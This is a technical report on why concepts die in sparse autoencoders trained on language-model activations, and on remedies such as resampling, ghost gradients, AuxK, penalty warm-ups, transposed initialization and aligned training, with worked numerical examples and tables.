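The barely active concepts were harder to explain than the dead ones. In small experiments, Bricken and colleagues could separate them from useful concepts by activation frequency alone. But in wide dictionaries with a strong penalty, the two groups' frequencies overlapped, so they also needed each concept's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

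In Neel Nanda's replication, also on a one-layer model, rarely active concepts made up more than half of the dictionary. They formed an ultra-low-frequency cluster, and nearly all of them had almost the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions differed. The shared encoder direction reappeared when Nanda trained another autoencoder from a different random start, so it seemed to reflect something in the language model, but Nanda could not work out what it meant. When Nanda forced the autoencoder to avoid this direction, a new cluster formed around a different one.

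In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation for the cluster. Its concepts put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Their decoder directions look random, which suggests that training never made them useful for the reconstruction. Whenever such a concept fires, it increases both the error and the penalty, so the gradient pushes its output down.

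The pre-encoder bias, b, turns this push into a shared direction. A weakly active neuron has nearly the same value on every input, and subtracting b leaves a constant that is usually not zero. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the concept's output, which is positive for a useless concept, and let η be the learning rate. Each time the concept fires, its weights change by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,G\,(x-b), \qquad \Delta b_{\text{enc}} = -\eta\,G.$$

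Suppose neuron 1 has a shifted value of 2 on some input, while neuron 2 is weakly active and has a shifted value of −0.5 on every input. A useless concept starts with all its weight on neuron 1. With η = 0.1 and G held at 1 for simplicity, repeated updates on this input give:

| Update | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 1.475 |
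| 2 | 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The weight on neuron 1 shrinks because that neuron made the concept fire. The weight on neuron 2 grows. Because neuron 2's shifted value is always −0.5, this weight now acts as a second negative bias, subtracting 0.1 from the score on every input. The concept can still fire if neuron 1's shifted value goes above 2.5, so it is very rare but not dead. Each such firing pushes the weights further in the same direction.

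The explanation fits Nanda's observations well. All useless concepts share the same weakly active neurons, so their encoder rows become similar, but nothing makes their decoder columns similar. The neurons belong to the language model, so they have the same effect on a new autoencoder. It also makes sense that avoiding the shared direction failed, because this gives the concepts nothing useful to represent.

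Useful concepts put similar weight on the weakly active neurons, but they also put weight on other neurons. Anthropic therefore concluded that the shared direction was a side effect, and that the underlying problem was the L1 penalty silencing concepts before they could find a useful direction. Anthropic presented this work as preliminary. The penalty cannot be the only cause, since Cunningham and colleagues saw concepts die without one.

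### Ghost gradients

Resampling repairs dead concepts through occasional large changes. In January 2024, Anthropic described ghost gradients, a way to repair them continuously. This method runs the dead concepts through a second pass, in which they do have a gradient, and trains them to reconstruct whatever the live concepts failed to. AuxK, an extra loss that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary, has the same aim.

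A concept counts as dead for this purpose if it has not fired in the last 2 million tokens. Let D be the set of dead concepts and r = x − x̂ the error left by the normal reconstruction. The second pass replaces ReLU with an exponential, which is positive for any score and always slopes upward:

$$h = \sum_{i \in D} e^{u_i}\,v_i, \qquad s = \text{sg}\!\left(\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{2\,\lVert h\rVert}\right),$$

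$$L_{\text{ghost}} = \text{sg}\!\left(\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert r-sh\rVert^2}\right)\lVert r-sh\rVert^2.$$

As before, sg tells training to treat a quantity as a constant. The factor s scales the dead concepts' combined output to half the length of the error. The factor in the last line makes the ghost loss as large as the normal reconstruction loss, and training minimizes the sum of the two along with the L1 penalty. The gradient for a dead concept's score is proportional to

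$$-\,e^{u_i}\;v_i\cdot(r-sh),$$

so the score rises if the concept's direction could help to explain the remaining error.

For example, suppose the error is r = (0, 2) and there are two dead concepts. The first has a score of −1 and a decoder column of (0, 1), which points in the same direction as the error. The second has a score of −2 and a column of (−1, 0), which is at a right angle to the error. Their combined output h is about (−0.14, 0.37), scaling turns it into (−0.35, 0.94), and r − sh is (0.35, 1.06). The gradient on the first score is about −6.4, so training raises it strongly. The gradient on the second is about 0.8, so training lowers it slightly. With ReLU, both gradients would have been zero because both scores are negative.

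Because the dead output is made shorter than the error, half of the error would remain even if h pointed exactly along it. Since s is held constant in the gradient, raising the scores appears to be the only way to reduce the remaining error. The scaling also keeps the gradient from vanishing when every dead concept has a very negative score, but it does not divide the gradient evenly. If two dead concepts match the error equally well but one has a score 9 lower, that one gets only about 1/8,000 of the other's gradient.

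Anthropic found that ghost gradients left very few dead concepts, and often none. Dictionaries trained this way were at least as good as resampled ones with the same number of live concepts. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for training, which is about the same increase as doubling the size of the dictionary. But very large dictionaries could easily have more than half their concepts dead even with resampling, and in that case adding ghost gradients would produce more live concepts than doubling the size.

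Anthropic did not use ghost gradients for long. In February, it reported a bug in its code that had marked every concept as dead for the first part of training, so they all received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in the first tests on larger ones, and Anthropic said it did not understand well why or when they helped.

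In March, Anthropic announced that several of its earlier improvements, including ghost gradients, no longer gave a meaningful benefit because other changes and bug fixes had lowered the loss and made them redundant. One plausible reading of the bug is that the extra gradient helped most at the very start of training, before concepts could die. If so, a better start to training could give the same benefit with less compute.

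### A recipe that needed no repairs

The recipe that Anthropic published in April 2024 uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Fewer than 1% of the concepts were dead at the end of training, counted over 10 million samples. The loss is

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\lVert v_i\rVert_2 .$$

Decoder columns can now have any length, and the penalty multiplies each concept's output by the length of its column. Otherwise, a concept could avoid the penalty by shrinking its output and lengthening its column. Anthropic considered this its most important change, but it judged its changes by their effect on the loss, not on dead concepts.

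Several other changes affect how concepts start:

- The decoder columns begin as short vectors in random directions, with a length of about 0.1.
- The encoder begins as the transpose of the decoder, so each concept detects the direction that it adds.
- The biases begin at zero, and the autoencoder no longer subtracts b from its input.
- A single constant rescales the data so that activation vectors have an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries.
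- The penalty weight λ begins at zero and rises steadily over the first 5% of training, typically to 5.

The matching encoder and decoder vectors give every concept a reasonable starting point. With zero biases, a concept fires only when v·x is positive, so the direction it adds already points partly toward the input. If the two vectors were unrelated, the added direction would point away from the input about half the time.

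A rough calculation shows why the slow introduction of the penalty, called a warm-up, would help. Suppose training has just begun, the reconstruction is still close to zero, and the activation vectors point evenly in all directions. When a concept fires, the gradient strengthens it only if

$$\hat v\cdot(x-\hat x) > \lambda/2,$$

where v̂ is its decoder column scaled to length 1. Since the activation vectors have length √n, their overlap with a random direction has a typical size of only 1. With λ = 5 from the start, the overlap has to exceed 2.5, which happens in about 1.2% of firings. The other 99% push the concept down, and it can fall silent before it has learned anything.

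With λ = 0, every one of those firings would strengthen the concept. In a run of 200,000 steps, λ reaches 0.5 at step 1,000, when about 80% of firings by a still-random concept would strengthen it. By step 10,000, when λ reaches its full value of 5, many concepts should have turned toward directions that matter. At that value, a concept whose overlap with the error is 10 when it fires reduces the loss four times as fast as the penalty raises it.

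Real activations are not so evenly spread, so these percentages are only a guide. But the argument fits Anthropic's account of the ultra-low-frequency cluster, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists too strong a penalty early in training as a cause of dead concepts. There is less direct evidence, because Anthropic had not tested each change separately, so the warm-up may explain only part of the low share of dead concepts.

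Anthropic had used the recipe without trouble for dictionaries of up to several million concepts. At such sizes, Anthropic said, the October 2023 setup often produced many dead concepts or many nearly identical ones. The recipe's one weakness, according to Anthropic, was that larger dictionaries had a larger reconstruction error at the start of training.

### Thirty-four million concepts

A month later, Templeton and colleagues used essentially this recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet but kept a much smaller share of concepts alive. The table gives the shares of concepts that were dead over 10 million tokens and the implied numbers of live concepts.

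| Concepts in dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Enlarging the dictionary still produced more live concepts, but with diminishing returns. In the last step, eight times as many units gave about 4.3 times as many live concepts.

Templeton and colleagues do not explain why the concepts died, but they expect better training procedures to reduce the number of dead ones. This suggests that they saw the deaths as a failure of training rather than a sign that there were no more concepts to find in Sonnet. Part of the rise may only reflect the short counting window.

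The training budget is another possible cause. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the largest dictionary to minimize the loss for a fixed amount of computation. In their tests, the best number of concepts grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps as computation increased, so each concept in a larger dictionary had fewer inputs to learn from. A run planned this way can leave many units dead if the live ones reduce the loss enough.

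The weak point in the April recipe could also have contributed. With columns of length 0.1 in evenly spread directions, about half of the m concepts fire on any input at the start, and together they produce a reconstruction of about

$$\hat x \approx \frac{m}{200\,n}\,x.$$

For activation vectors with n = 4,096 entries, a dictionary of 1 million concepts would start with a reconstruction 1.3 times the input, which is close to the correct size, while a dictionary of 34 million would start at 41 times the input. With the larger dictionary, the error x − x̂ would point away from the input, and training would strongly push down every concept that fired, whatever the value of λ. The real overshoot may have been smaller, because Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet's activation vectors and it adjusted the starting length of the columns somewhat for different dictionaries.

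Live concepts could be useful even when a high share of a dictionary was dead. The largest Sonnet dictionary contains a concept that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder trained only on text. Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, used a dictionary of 131,072 concepts for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model. Most of the concepts were dead, and they did not consider the dictionary a particularly good one. Even so, adding a single live concept for anger to the model's activations steered it toward angry text more effectively than an established method that did not use a dictionary. Such results depend on the concepts that a dictionary found, so they reveal little about what the dead units might have represented.

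### Setting each concept's starting rate

By January 2025, Anthropic had changed the start of training again. It now multiplied the initial encoder by n/m, so that a larger dictionary no longer begins with a larger reconstruction. It also set each concept's bias from data so that, at the start, every concept fires on the same share of inputs:

$$\Pr\big(w_i\cdot x + b_i > \theta_i\big) = \frac{10{,}000}{m}.$$

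Here b_i is the concept's entry in b_enc, and θ_i is a learned threshold that its score has to exceed. Each concept fires on about 1% of inputs in a dictionary of 1 million concepts, and on about 1 in 3,400 inputs in a dictionary of 34 million. In both cases, roughly 10,000 concepts fire on an average input.

To find the bias, one computes w_i·x on a sample of inputs and picks the value that lets the right share of them through. Take ten inputs, a threshold of 1 and a target rate of 20%:

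| Concept | Values of w·x, highest first | Bias | Inputs on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −3, −5 | −4 | 2 |
| B | −2, −3, −6, −7, −8, −8, −9, −10, −12, −15 | 5 | 2 |

With a bias of zero, A would fire on five inputs and B on none, so B would be dead from the start, like the concepts that point away from the data in an MLP layer. The new bias of 5 raises B's two highest values to 3 and 2, above the threshold, so B receives a gradient from the start whichever way its encoder row points.

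The rule fixes only the starting point, and training can still make a concept stop firing. Anthropic therefore added two protections. It extended the warm-up of the sparsity penalty from the first 5% of training to the whole of it. It also added a small loss that penalizes each concept that does not fire on an input, in proportion to how far its score falls below its threshold, so the concept still receives a gradient. The weight on this loss has to be tiny, 0.000003 in Anthropic's setup, because the loss acts on nearly every input. A concept that fires on 1 token in 10,000 receives this upward push 9,999 times for each time it fires.

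With these choices, training starts with far too many active concepts, 10,000 per token, and gradually reduces the number. The Sonnet dictionaries had ended up with fewer than 300. Makhzani and Frey used a similar approach in 2013, starting with a large k and lowering it during training. Anthropic thought the bias rule was important for avoiding dead concepts and found the extra loss extremely helpful, but it did not report what share of concepts were dead in the new setup and had not tested most of the choices separately.

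## OpenAI's 16-million-concept dictionary for GPT-4

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries came out, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million concepts for GPT-4. Only 7% of them were dead, compared with 65% in the largest Sonnet dictionary, counted over the same 10-million-token window. That left about 15 million live concepts, more than Anthropic had obtained from twice as many units. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of concepts died in their tests without countermeasures. They credit the difference to an extra loss, AuxK, and to an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder. Together with top-k selection, these became the usual recipe for later sparse autoencoders.

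Gao and colleagues trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens to describe the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The comparison with Sonnet is rough because the language models, selection rules and training budgets all differed. The GPT-4 run stopped before its loss had levelled off because the computing budget ran out. In the team's smaller tests, the number of dead concepts usually fell during training, so a longer run might have left fewer than 7% of the concepts dead.

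The dictionary was incomplete despite its low share of dead concepts. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### How AuxK gives a dead concept a gradient

AuxK trains dead concepts to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. A concept joins the dead list once it has gone 10 million tokens without firing. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens, so this takes about 76 training steps. On each input, the method takes the error of the normal reconstruction, picks the k_aux dead concepts with the highest scores, and uses them to reconstruct that error:

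$$e = x-\hat x, \qquad \hat e = \sum_{i\in S} u_i\,v_i, \qquad L = \lVert e\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert_2^2 .$$

S is the set of dead concepts picked for this input, u_i is a concept's score and v_i is its decoder column. Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two near half the length of the activation vector, typically 512, and α to 1/32. They report that training was not very sensitive to either value. They also rescale the extra loss separately for each token, because the size of the error changes during training.

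In normal training, a silent concept's gradient is zero because the factor g_i is zero. AuxK adds a second route to the same encoder row. If we ignore the rescaling and treat e as a constant, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,(\alpha L_{\text{aux}})}{\partial w_i} = -2\alpha\;v_i\cdot(e-\hat e)\;h_i\;(x-b),$$

where L_aux is the squared length of e − ê, and h_i is 1 if concept i is in S and 0 otherwise. To get a gradient, the concept now has to outrank only other dead concepts.

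For example, take x = (2, 3), zero biases and k = 1. The live concept A has encoder row and decoder column (1, 0), so its score is 2, the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the error is (0, 3). A dead concept B has encoder row (0, 0.2) and decoder column (0, 1), so its score is 0.6. B reconstructs the error as (0, 0.6), leaving (0, 2.4). With α = 1/32, the gradient on B's row is (−0.3, −0.45). At a learning rate of 0.1, with the decoder held fixed, one update raises B's score to about 0.8. After eleven updates the score passes 2, so B replaces A on this input and the main loss trains B from then on. The replacement lowers the squared error from 9 to about 4.9.

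AuxK can raise B's score only as far as the error along B's decoder column. If x were (2, 1.5), the score would level off at 1.5, below A's, and B would stay inactive on this input however long AuxK ran. AuxK trains a dead concept to describe the error well, but the concept becomes active only if its score is among the top k.

AuxK adds about 10% to the compute needed for training, far less than its predecessor, ghost gradients. The most compute-intensive part of training is scoring every concept, including the dead ones. The encoder has already done this, so AuxK mainly has to decode a few hundred more concepts.

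Only a few hundred dead concepts can receive a gradient from each input. In a dictionary of 2 million concepts with 90% dead, that is 512 out of 1.8 million. The selection varies from input to input, and the number of dead concepts falls as some revive, but a concept that never ranks near the top of the dead ones still receives no gradient.

Later work has adapted the method to other designs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains concepts for several layers of a language model at once and lets the dead concepts from all layers compete in a single pool, as the live concepts do.

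Gao and colleagues' code applies ReLU after top-k selection, which makes little difference in the main pass because the highest scores there are almost always positive. But dead concepts often have negative scores, so if the auxiliary pass also uses ReLU, their outputs and gradients are zero again. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of vision-language models back to training examples, ran into this problem and used a leaky rectifier, which passes a small part of each negative score instead of removing it. In a synthetic check, concepts whose scores stayed negative got no gradient with ReLU and a nonzero one with the leaky version. Using the raw negative scores would also restore the gradient, but it produced overly large outputs.

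Simon and colleagues describe AuxK and ghost gradients as methods for reviving dead concepts, based on the assumption that these concepts are stuck. This approach can fail when the activations have a large constant offset.

### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

Gao and colleagues initialize each concept with a random decoder column and an encoder row that points in the same direction. Training can then change the two independently. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, developed at about the same time, uses the same initialization.

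This start has an especially large effect with top-k selection, because the k concepts selected for an input are then those whose decoder columns lie closest to it. Suppose the activation vectors have 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, and the dictionary has 2 million concepts with k = 32. The cosine similarity between a random direction and the input typically has a magnitude of about 0.036, but the best 32 out of 2 million all exceed about 0.15. With suitable scaling, the sum of these 32 columns would account for almost half of the input's squared length before any training. If the encoder rows and decoder columns were unrelated, the selected columns would point in random directions and account for almost nothing.

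The match improves as the dictionary grows, because more random columns lie near any given input. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary initialized this way would be optimal before any training.

To compare the effects of the two measures, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2 million concepts on GPT-2 small with k = 32, using AuxK, the transposed start, both or neither. With either measure or both, the number of dead concepts rose sharply early in training and then generally declined. They attribute most of the reduction to using both measures together. The early rise fits Makhzani and Frey's account of top-k selection.

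The transposed start also substantially lowered the reconstruction error in a smaller dictionary of 131,072 concepts. Another part of the recipe, scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions have the same length as the inputs, made no difference with the transposed start and was slightly harmful without it. Gao and colleagues also noticed that lower learning rates left fewer concepts dead, but they did not test this systematically.

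AuxK can greatly reduce the number of dead concepts. A more recent paper, *Size Doesn't Matter*, switched it off for dictionaries of about 16,000 concepts on Qwen3-8B, and between 61% and 83% of the concepts died, depending on the layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the range was 54% to 69%. With AuxK on, almost none died on Qwen3-8B, even in a dictionary four times as large.

A dead share near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary's concepts are useful. In the same paper, AuxK nearly eliminated the difference in dead concepts between the standard encoder and the one that scores concepts by angle, and their reconstructions were nearly equal. But the angle-based dictionary did 14.6% better on a test of how well a few concepts could identify known properties of the text. On attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, too, revived concepts added little.

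Gao and colleagues also kept dead concepts low with methods other than AuxK. For comparison, they trained autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty, using resampling on GPT-2 small and a penalty warm-up on GPT-4. These autoencoders generally had as few dead concepts as the top-k dictionaries, or fewer. Better reconstruction at the same sparsity is therefore a stronger reason to choose top-k over an L1 penalty than its effect on dead concepts.

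AuxK also sets an approximate lower limit on how often concepts fire, because a concept that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens keeps returning to the dead list, where AuxK pushes it to fire. Gao and colleagues' histogram of activation frequencies has a single peak, roughly bell-shaped on a log scale. Bricken and colleagues had found two peaks, one of them a cluster of barely active concepts. The absence of that cluster here fits Anthropic's view that the L1 penalty caused it, since top-k selection has no such penalty.

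### Fewer active concepts, more dead ones

With top-k selection, a concept in a dictionary of n concepts fires on a fraction k/n of inputs on average, so lowering k gives each concept fewer chances to fire and be trained.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, give the clearest figures. They trained top-k autoencoders on embeddings, which are vectors that summarize whole texts, to explain why a medical search system retrieves a particular document. They used embeddings from three models and counted dead concepts for two of them, Google's Gemini embedding model and the open model BGE. All the autoencoders started with matching encoder and decoder directions. A concept counted as dead if it fired on none of the training documents or queries. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs.

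| Embeddings | Concepts n | k | k/n | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,216 | 64 | 0.7% | 29.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 128 | 1.4% | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 64 | 2.1% | 5.4% | – |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 256 | 2.8% | 4.1% | – |
| BGE | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 1.2% | – |
| BGE | 3,072 | 256 | 8.3% | 1.0% | – |

Without AuxK, the dead share falls each time k/n rises, even though the rows mix two embedding models and two dictionary sizes. Six rows are not many, but they suggest that k matters relative to dictionary size. The deaths are unlikely to result from a short sample, because the corpus has over 200,000 texts and an average Gemini concept would fire more than 1,500 times even at k = 64.

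AuxK reduced the number of dead Gemini concepts from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64 and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128. The transposed start had therefore not been enough by itself at k = 64. The 95% confidence intervals, 38 ± 116 and 184 ± 153, overlap too widely to conclude that AuxK works better at the lower k.

A low k also makes revival harder, because the weakest selected concept then has a higher score. Suppose the live concepts' scores on an input are 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and AuxK has trained a dead concept to a score of 4. With k = 5, the dead concept replaces the one that scores 1 and starts to fire. With k = 2, it would need a score above 5, so it does not fire.

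MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found a similar pattern when they trained dictionaries on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting network. They used AuxK with a window of 5 million vectors and tried values of k from 16 to 256, with 2,048 to 16,384 concepts. Dead concepts took much longer to revive in the sparser dictionaries, especially those with many concepts. In some, the share of live concepts never reached 90%, although about 2.4 billion vectors were available. At low k, enlarging the dictionary had no measurable effect on the reconstruction error, perhaps because so many of the added concepts stayed dead.

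MacMillan and Ouellette made only one pass through their data and suggest that a different α or k_aux might help. Even so, their dictionary with 4,096 concepts and k = 32 contained a concept that tracked tropical cyclones far better than any single neuron. Strengthening or weakening that concept made GraphCast's predicted hurricanes stronger or weaker.

In both studies, the dictionaries might have had more units than there were concepts to find. *SynthSAEBench* rules this out by generating its data from 16,384 known concepts and giving the autoencoders only 4,096 units. With BatchTopK and AuxK, dead concepts still increased when k fell to 15, the lowest value tested. An average input contains 34 of the known concepts, so at k = 15 more than half of them cannot have their own active unit.

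Rare concepts do not explain these dead units either. The count covered 1 million inputs, and the rarest known concept is set to occur about once in 2,000, so a unit that detected it reliably would have fired about 500 times. Some of the units fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window for the dead list. *SynthSAEBench* presents this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. The rules of AuxK may contribute, because a single firing takes a unit off the dead list, and AuxK then gives it no more help until another full window has passed.

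The problem was worse in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several nested dictionaries at once. The first 128 concepts must reconstruct the input on their own, and so must the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Standard AuxK trains every dead concept on the small error that the full dictionary leaves. For a dead concept among the first 128, the relevant error is the much larger one that those 128 leave. *SynthSAEBench* therefore gives each nested dictionary an auxiliary loss computed from that dictionary's error. This reduced the number of dead concepts, most clearly at low k, but did not eliminate them.

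Two other designs avoided this problem on the same data. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty kept their concepts alive without any auxiliary loss, provided the penalty increased gradually at the start. Matching pursuit autoencoders had no dead concepts in any setting. They choose concepts one at a time, taking the one whose decoder column best matches the remaining error, so they have no separate encoder row that can get stuck. They also had the best reconstructions, but their concepts matched the known ones poorly.

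Raising k can reduce the number of dead concepts, but it can also make a dictionary harder to interpret. For GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries with k = 512 contained many concepts that fired very often and were noticeably harder to interpret. When k is close to the number of entries in the vector, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well by learning the few hundred directions along which they vary most and using those directions on nearly every input.

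The amount of training matters as well as k, because over T tokens an average concept in a dictionary of n concepts fires kT/n times. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to settle grew roughly as n^0.65. By that rule, a dictionary 16 times as large needs only about 6 times as many tokens, so each concept fires on average 38% as many times during training. They note that this trend can't continue forever, because the number of inputs each concept learns from would approach zero.

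### Keeping encoder and decoder aligned throughout training

The transposed start sets the relation between a concept's encoder row and decoder column only at the first step. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) maintain part of this relation throughout training. Their alignment score is the inner product of the row and column, w_i · v_i. In published autoencoders for three language models, the scores formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. Concepts with scores near 1 were more likely to reappear in a second autoencoder and tended to be easier to interpret.

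A simple case shows why 1 is the natural value. If a single concept without biases reconstructs an input x perfectly, then x = (w · x)v, so x is a multiple of v, say x = cv. Substituting gives cv = c(w · v)v, so w · v = 1.

Aligned training enforces this value for every concept. Training adjusts a free vector a_i, and the encoder row is calculated from it:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1-a_i\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\,v_i .$$

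With a = (3, 1) and v = (0, 2), the inner product a · v is 2 and the fraction is −1/4, so w is (3, 0.5) and w · v is 1. The correction changes a only along v. The first component, 3, is at a right angle to v and stays the same, so the encoder can still use directions that the decoder does not add. The method has no settings to tune and needs no extra loss term.

The constraint ensures that an input pointing exactly along v raises the concept's score, so the encoder row can never point away from the direction that the concept adds. It does not guarantee that the concept fires, because the bias can still be very negative and other concepts can still outrank it. The three concepts in the small top-k example at the start of this report all have an alignment score of 1, and two of them were silent. The constraint also doesn't give a silent concept a gradient, so aligned training has to work by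 preventing concepts from falling silent.

In practice, aligned training prevented nearly all deaths. Brzozowski and Chung trained autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens. With 4,096 concepts, a ReLU and an L1 penalty, standard training left about 20% of concepts dead, while aligned training left almost none. The result held for top-k and BatchTopK dictionaries of about 65,000 concepts, and for a run ten times as long on Gemma. It also held when aligned training was combined with p-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active concepts. P-annealing alone left about 27% dead.

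At matched sparsity, aligned ReLU autoencoders also had better reconstruction than standard ones, on both language models and at all three dictionary sizes. Forcing the encoder row and decoder column to be identical, as Cunningham and colleagues had done, also reduced the number of dead concepts but made reconstruction worse, probably because concepts overlap. Detecting one concept well sometimes requires subtracting evidence for a similar one, which an encoder row cannot do if it must equal the decoder column.

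Aligned dictionaries from different random starts also resembled each other more than standard ones did. Another test removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier that predicts a person's profession. Results on this test were mixed for Gemma, where standard training did slightly better for the sparsest dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung criticize resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK for acting after concepts have died instead of addressing why they die. But they don't directly compare the share of dead concepts with and without AuxK, which already brings that share close to zero in many settings. A dictionary with a very low k would be a harder test, since AuxK has worked less well there and a perfectly aligned concept can still fail to rank among the top k.

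## Attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B

Matching a concept's encoder row to its decoder column helps only if both point in a useful direction. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* that random directions are a poor start for attention outputs, because these activations vary in only some of the available directions. In a top-k dictionary of 1 million concepts for Llama-3.1-8B, 87% of the concepts died under standard training. Changing both the initialization and the optimizer reduced this to below 1%. The paper was first posted in August 2025 and revised in February 2026, and the conference version is titled *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2026).

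### How many directions the activations fill

An attention block brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Llama-3.1-8B, each block has 32 heads, and each head produces 128 numbers per token. Together these numbers form a vector z with 4,096 entries. The block multiplies z by a matrix called the output projection, W_O, to get the attention output, o = zW_O, which it adds to the residual stream.

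Effective rank measures how many directions a set of activation vectors really varies in. One first finds the principal directions of the data, which are at right angles to one another and ordered by how much the data vary along them. If s_i is the spread along direction i, then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

This is the formula for the effective number of concepts, applied to directions instead of concepts. If two directions have variances 9 and 1, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325, and the effective rank is 1.38. With equal variances it would be 2. Simon and colleagues use variances for s_i, but the original definition uses singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The standard deviations in this example are 3 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.75. Effective ranks from different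 papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

Attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the effective rank is 2,506 out of 4,096 for attention outputs and 3,611 for the residual stream. The first version of the paper instead counted the directions needed to cover 99% of the variance and found a similar gap.

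The weaker directions also contribute less to the language model's predictions. Replacing the attention outputs with zeros makes the predictions worse, but keeping only the strongest 25% of directions avoids 95% of that harm. Avoiding 95% of the harm requires 78% of the directions for MLP outputs and 86% for the residual stream.

The gap between attention and MLP outputs appeared in every model and dataset tested, but the gap between attention outputs and the residual stream was less consistent. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream's effective rank on computer code was 2,000, below the 2,410 for attention outputs. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, it was also lower on ordinary text, at 990 compared with 1,122.

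To find where the low rank comes from, Wang, Ge and colleagues split the variance of the output along any direction e (a vector of length 1) into two factors:

$$\text{Var}(o\cdot e) = \lVert v\rVert^2\;\text{Var}(z\cdot \hat v), \qquad v = W_O\,e,$$

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The second factor measures how much the heads' combined output varies, and the first how much the output projection stretches or shrinks that variation. Along the strongest directions, the output's variance followed the variance of z. Along the weakest, it was low mainly because W_O shrank the signal.

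The conference version attributes the low rank to overlap among the heads' output subspaces. The two explanations are compatible, because W_O has one block of rows per head, which determines where that head can write. Two heads that each write to two directions can fill four dimensions, but only three if they share a direction. Llama's 32 heads, with 128 directions each, could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if none of them overlapped.

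### Low rank and dead concepts

Llama Scope has autoencoders of the same size and sparsity for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so dead concepts can be compared across the whole model. In a count on 10 million tokens, the autoencoders trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead concepts.

The researchers also trained new autoencoders with several dictionary sizes and values of k. The table gives the dead shares for k = 32.

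| Activations | Effective rank | 16,384 concepts | 32,768 concepts | 65,536 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention output | 2,351 | 84.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 1.6% | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Layer 15 attention output | 2,506 | 68.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| Layer 23 attention output | 2,654 | 58.5% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
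| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

In every layer, the attention dictionary has many more dead concepts than the residual-stream dictionary of the same size. But effective rank doesn't explain much of the variation in dead concepts. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet in the largest dictionaries 61.3% of concepts died at one layer and 1.4% at the other. For attention outputs, with k = 128 and 32,768 concepts, 39.0% of concepts were dead at layer 23 and 25.6% at layer 15, even though the layer 23 output has a higher effective rank.

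### Why a random direction does badly

A random direction lies partly in a subspace that the data barely occupy. That part of the encoder row picks up almost no signal, and the same part of the decoder column adds a component to the reconstruction that was not in the activation.

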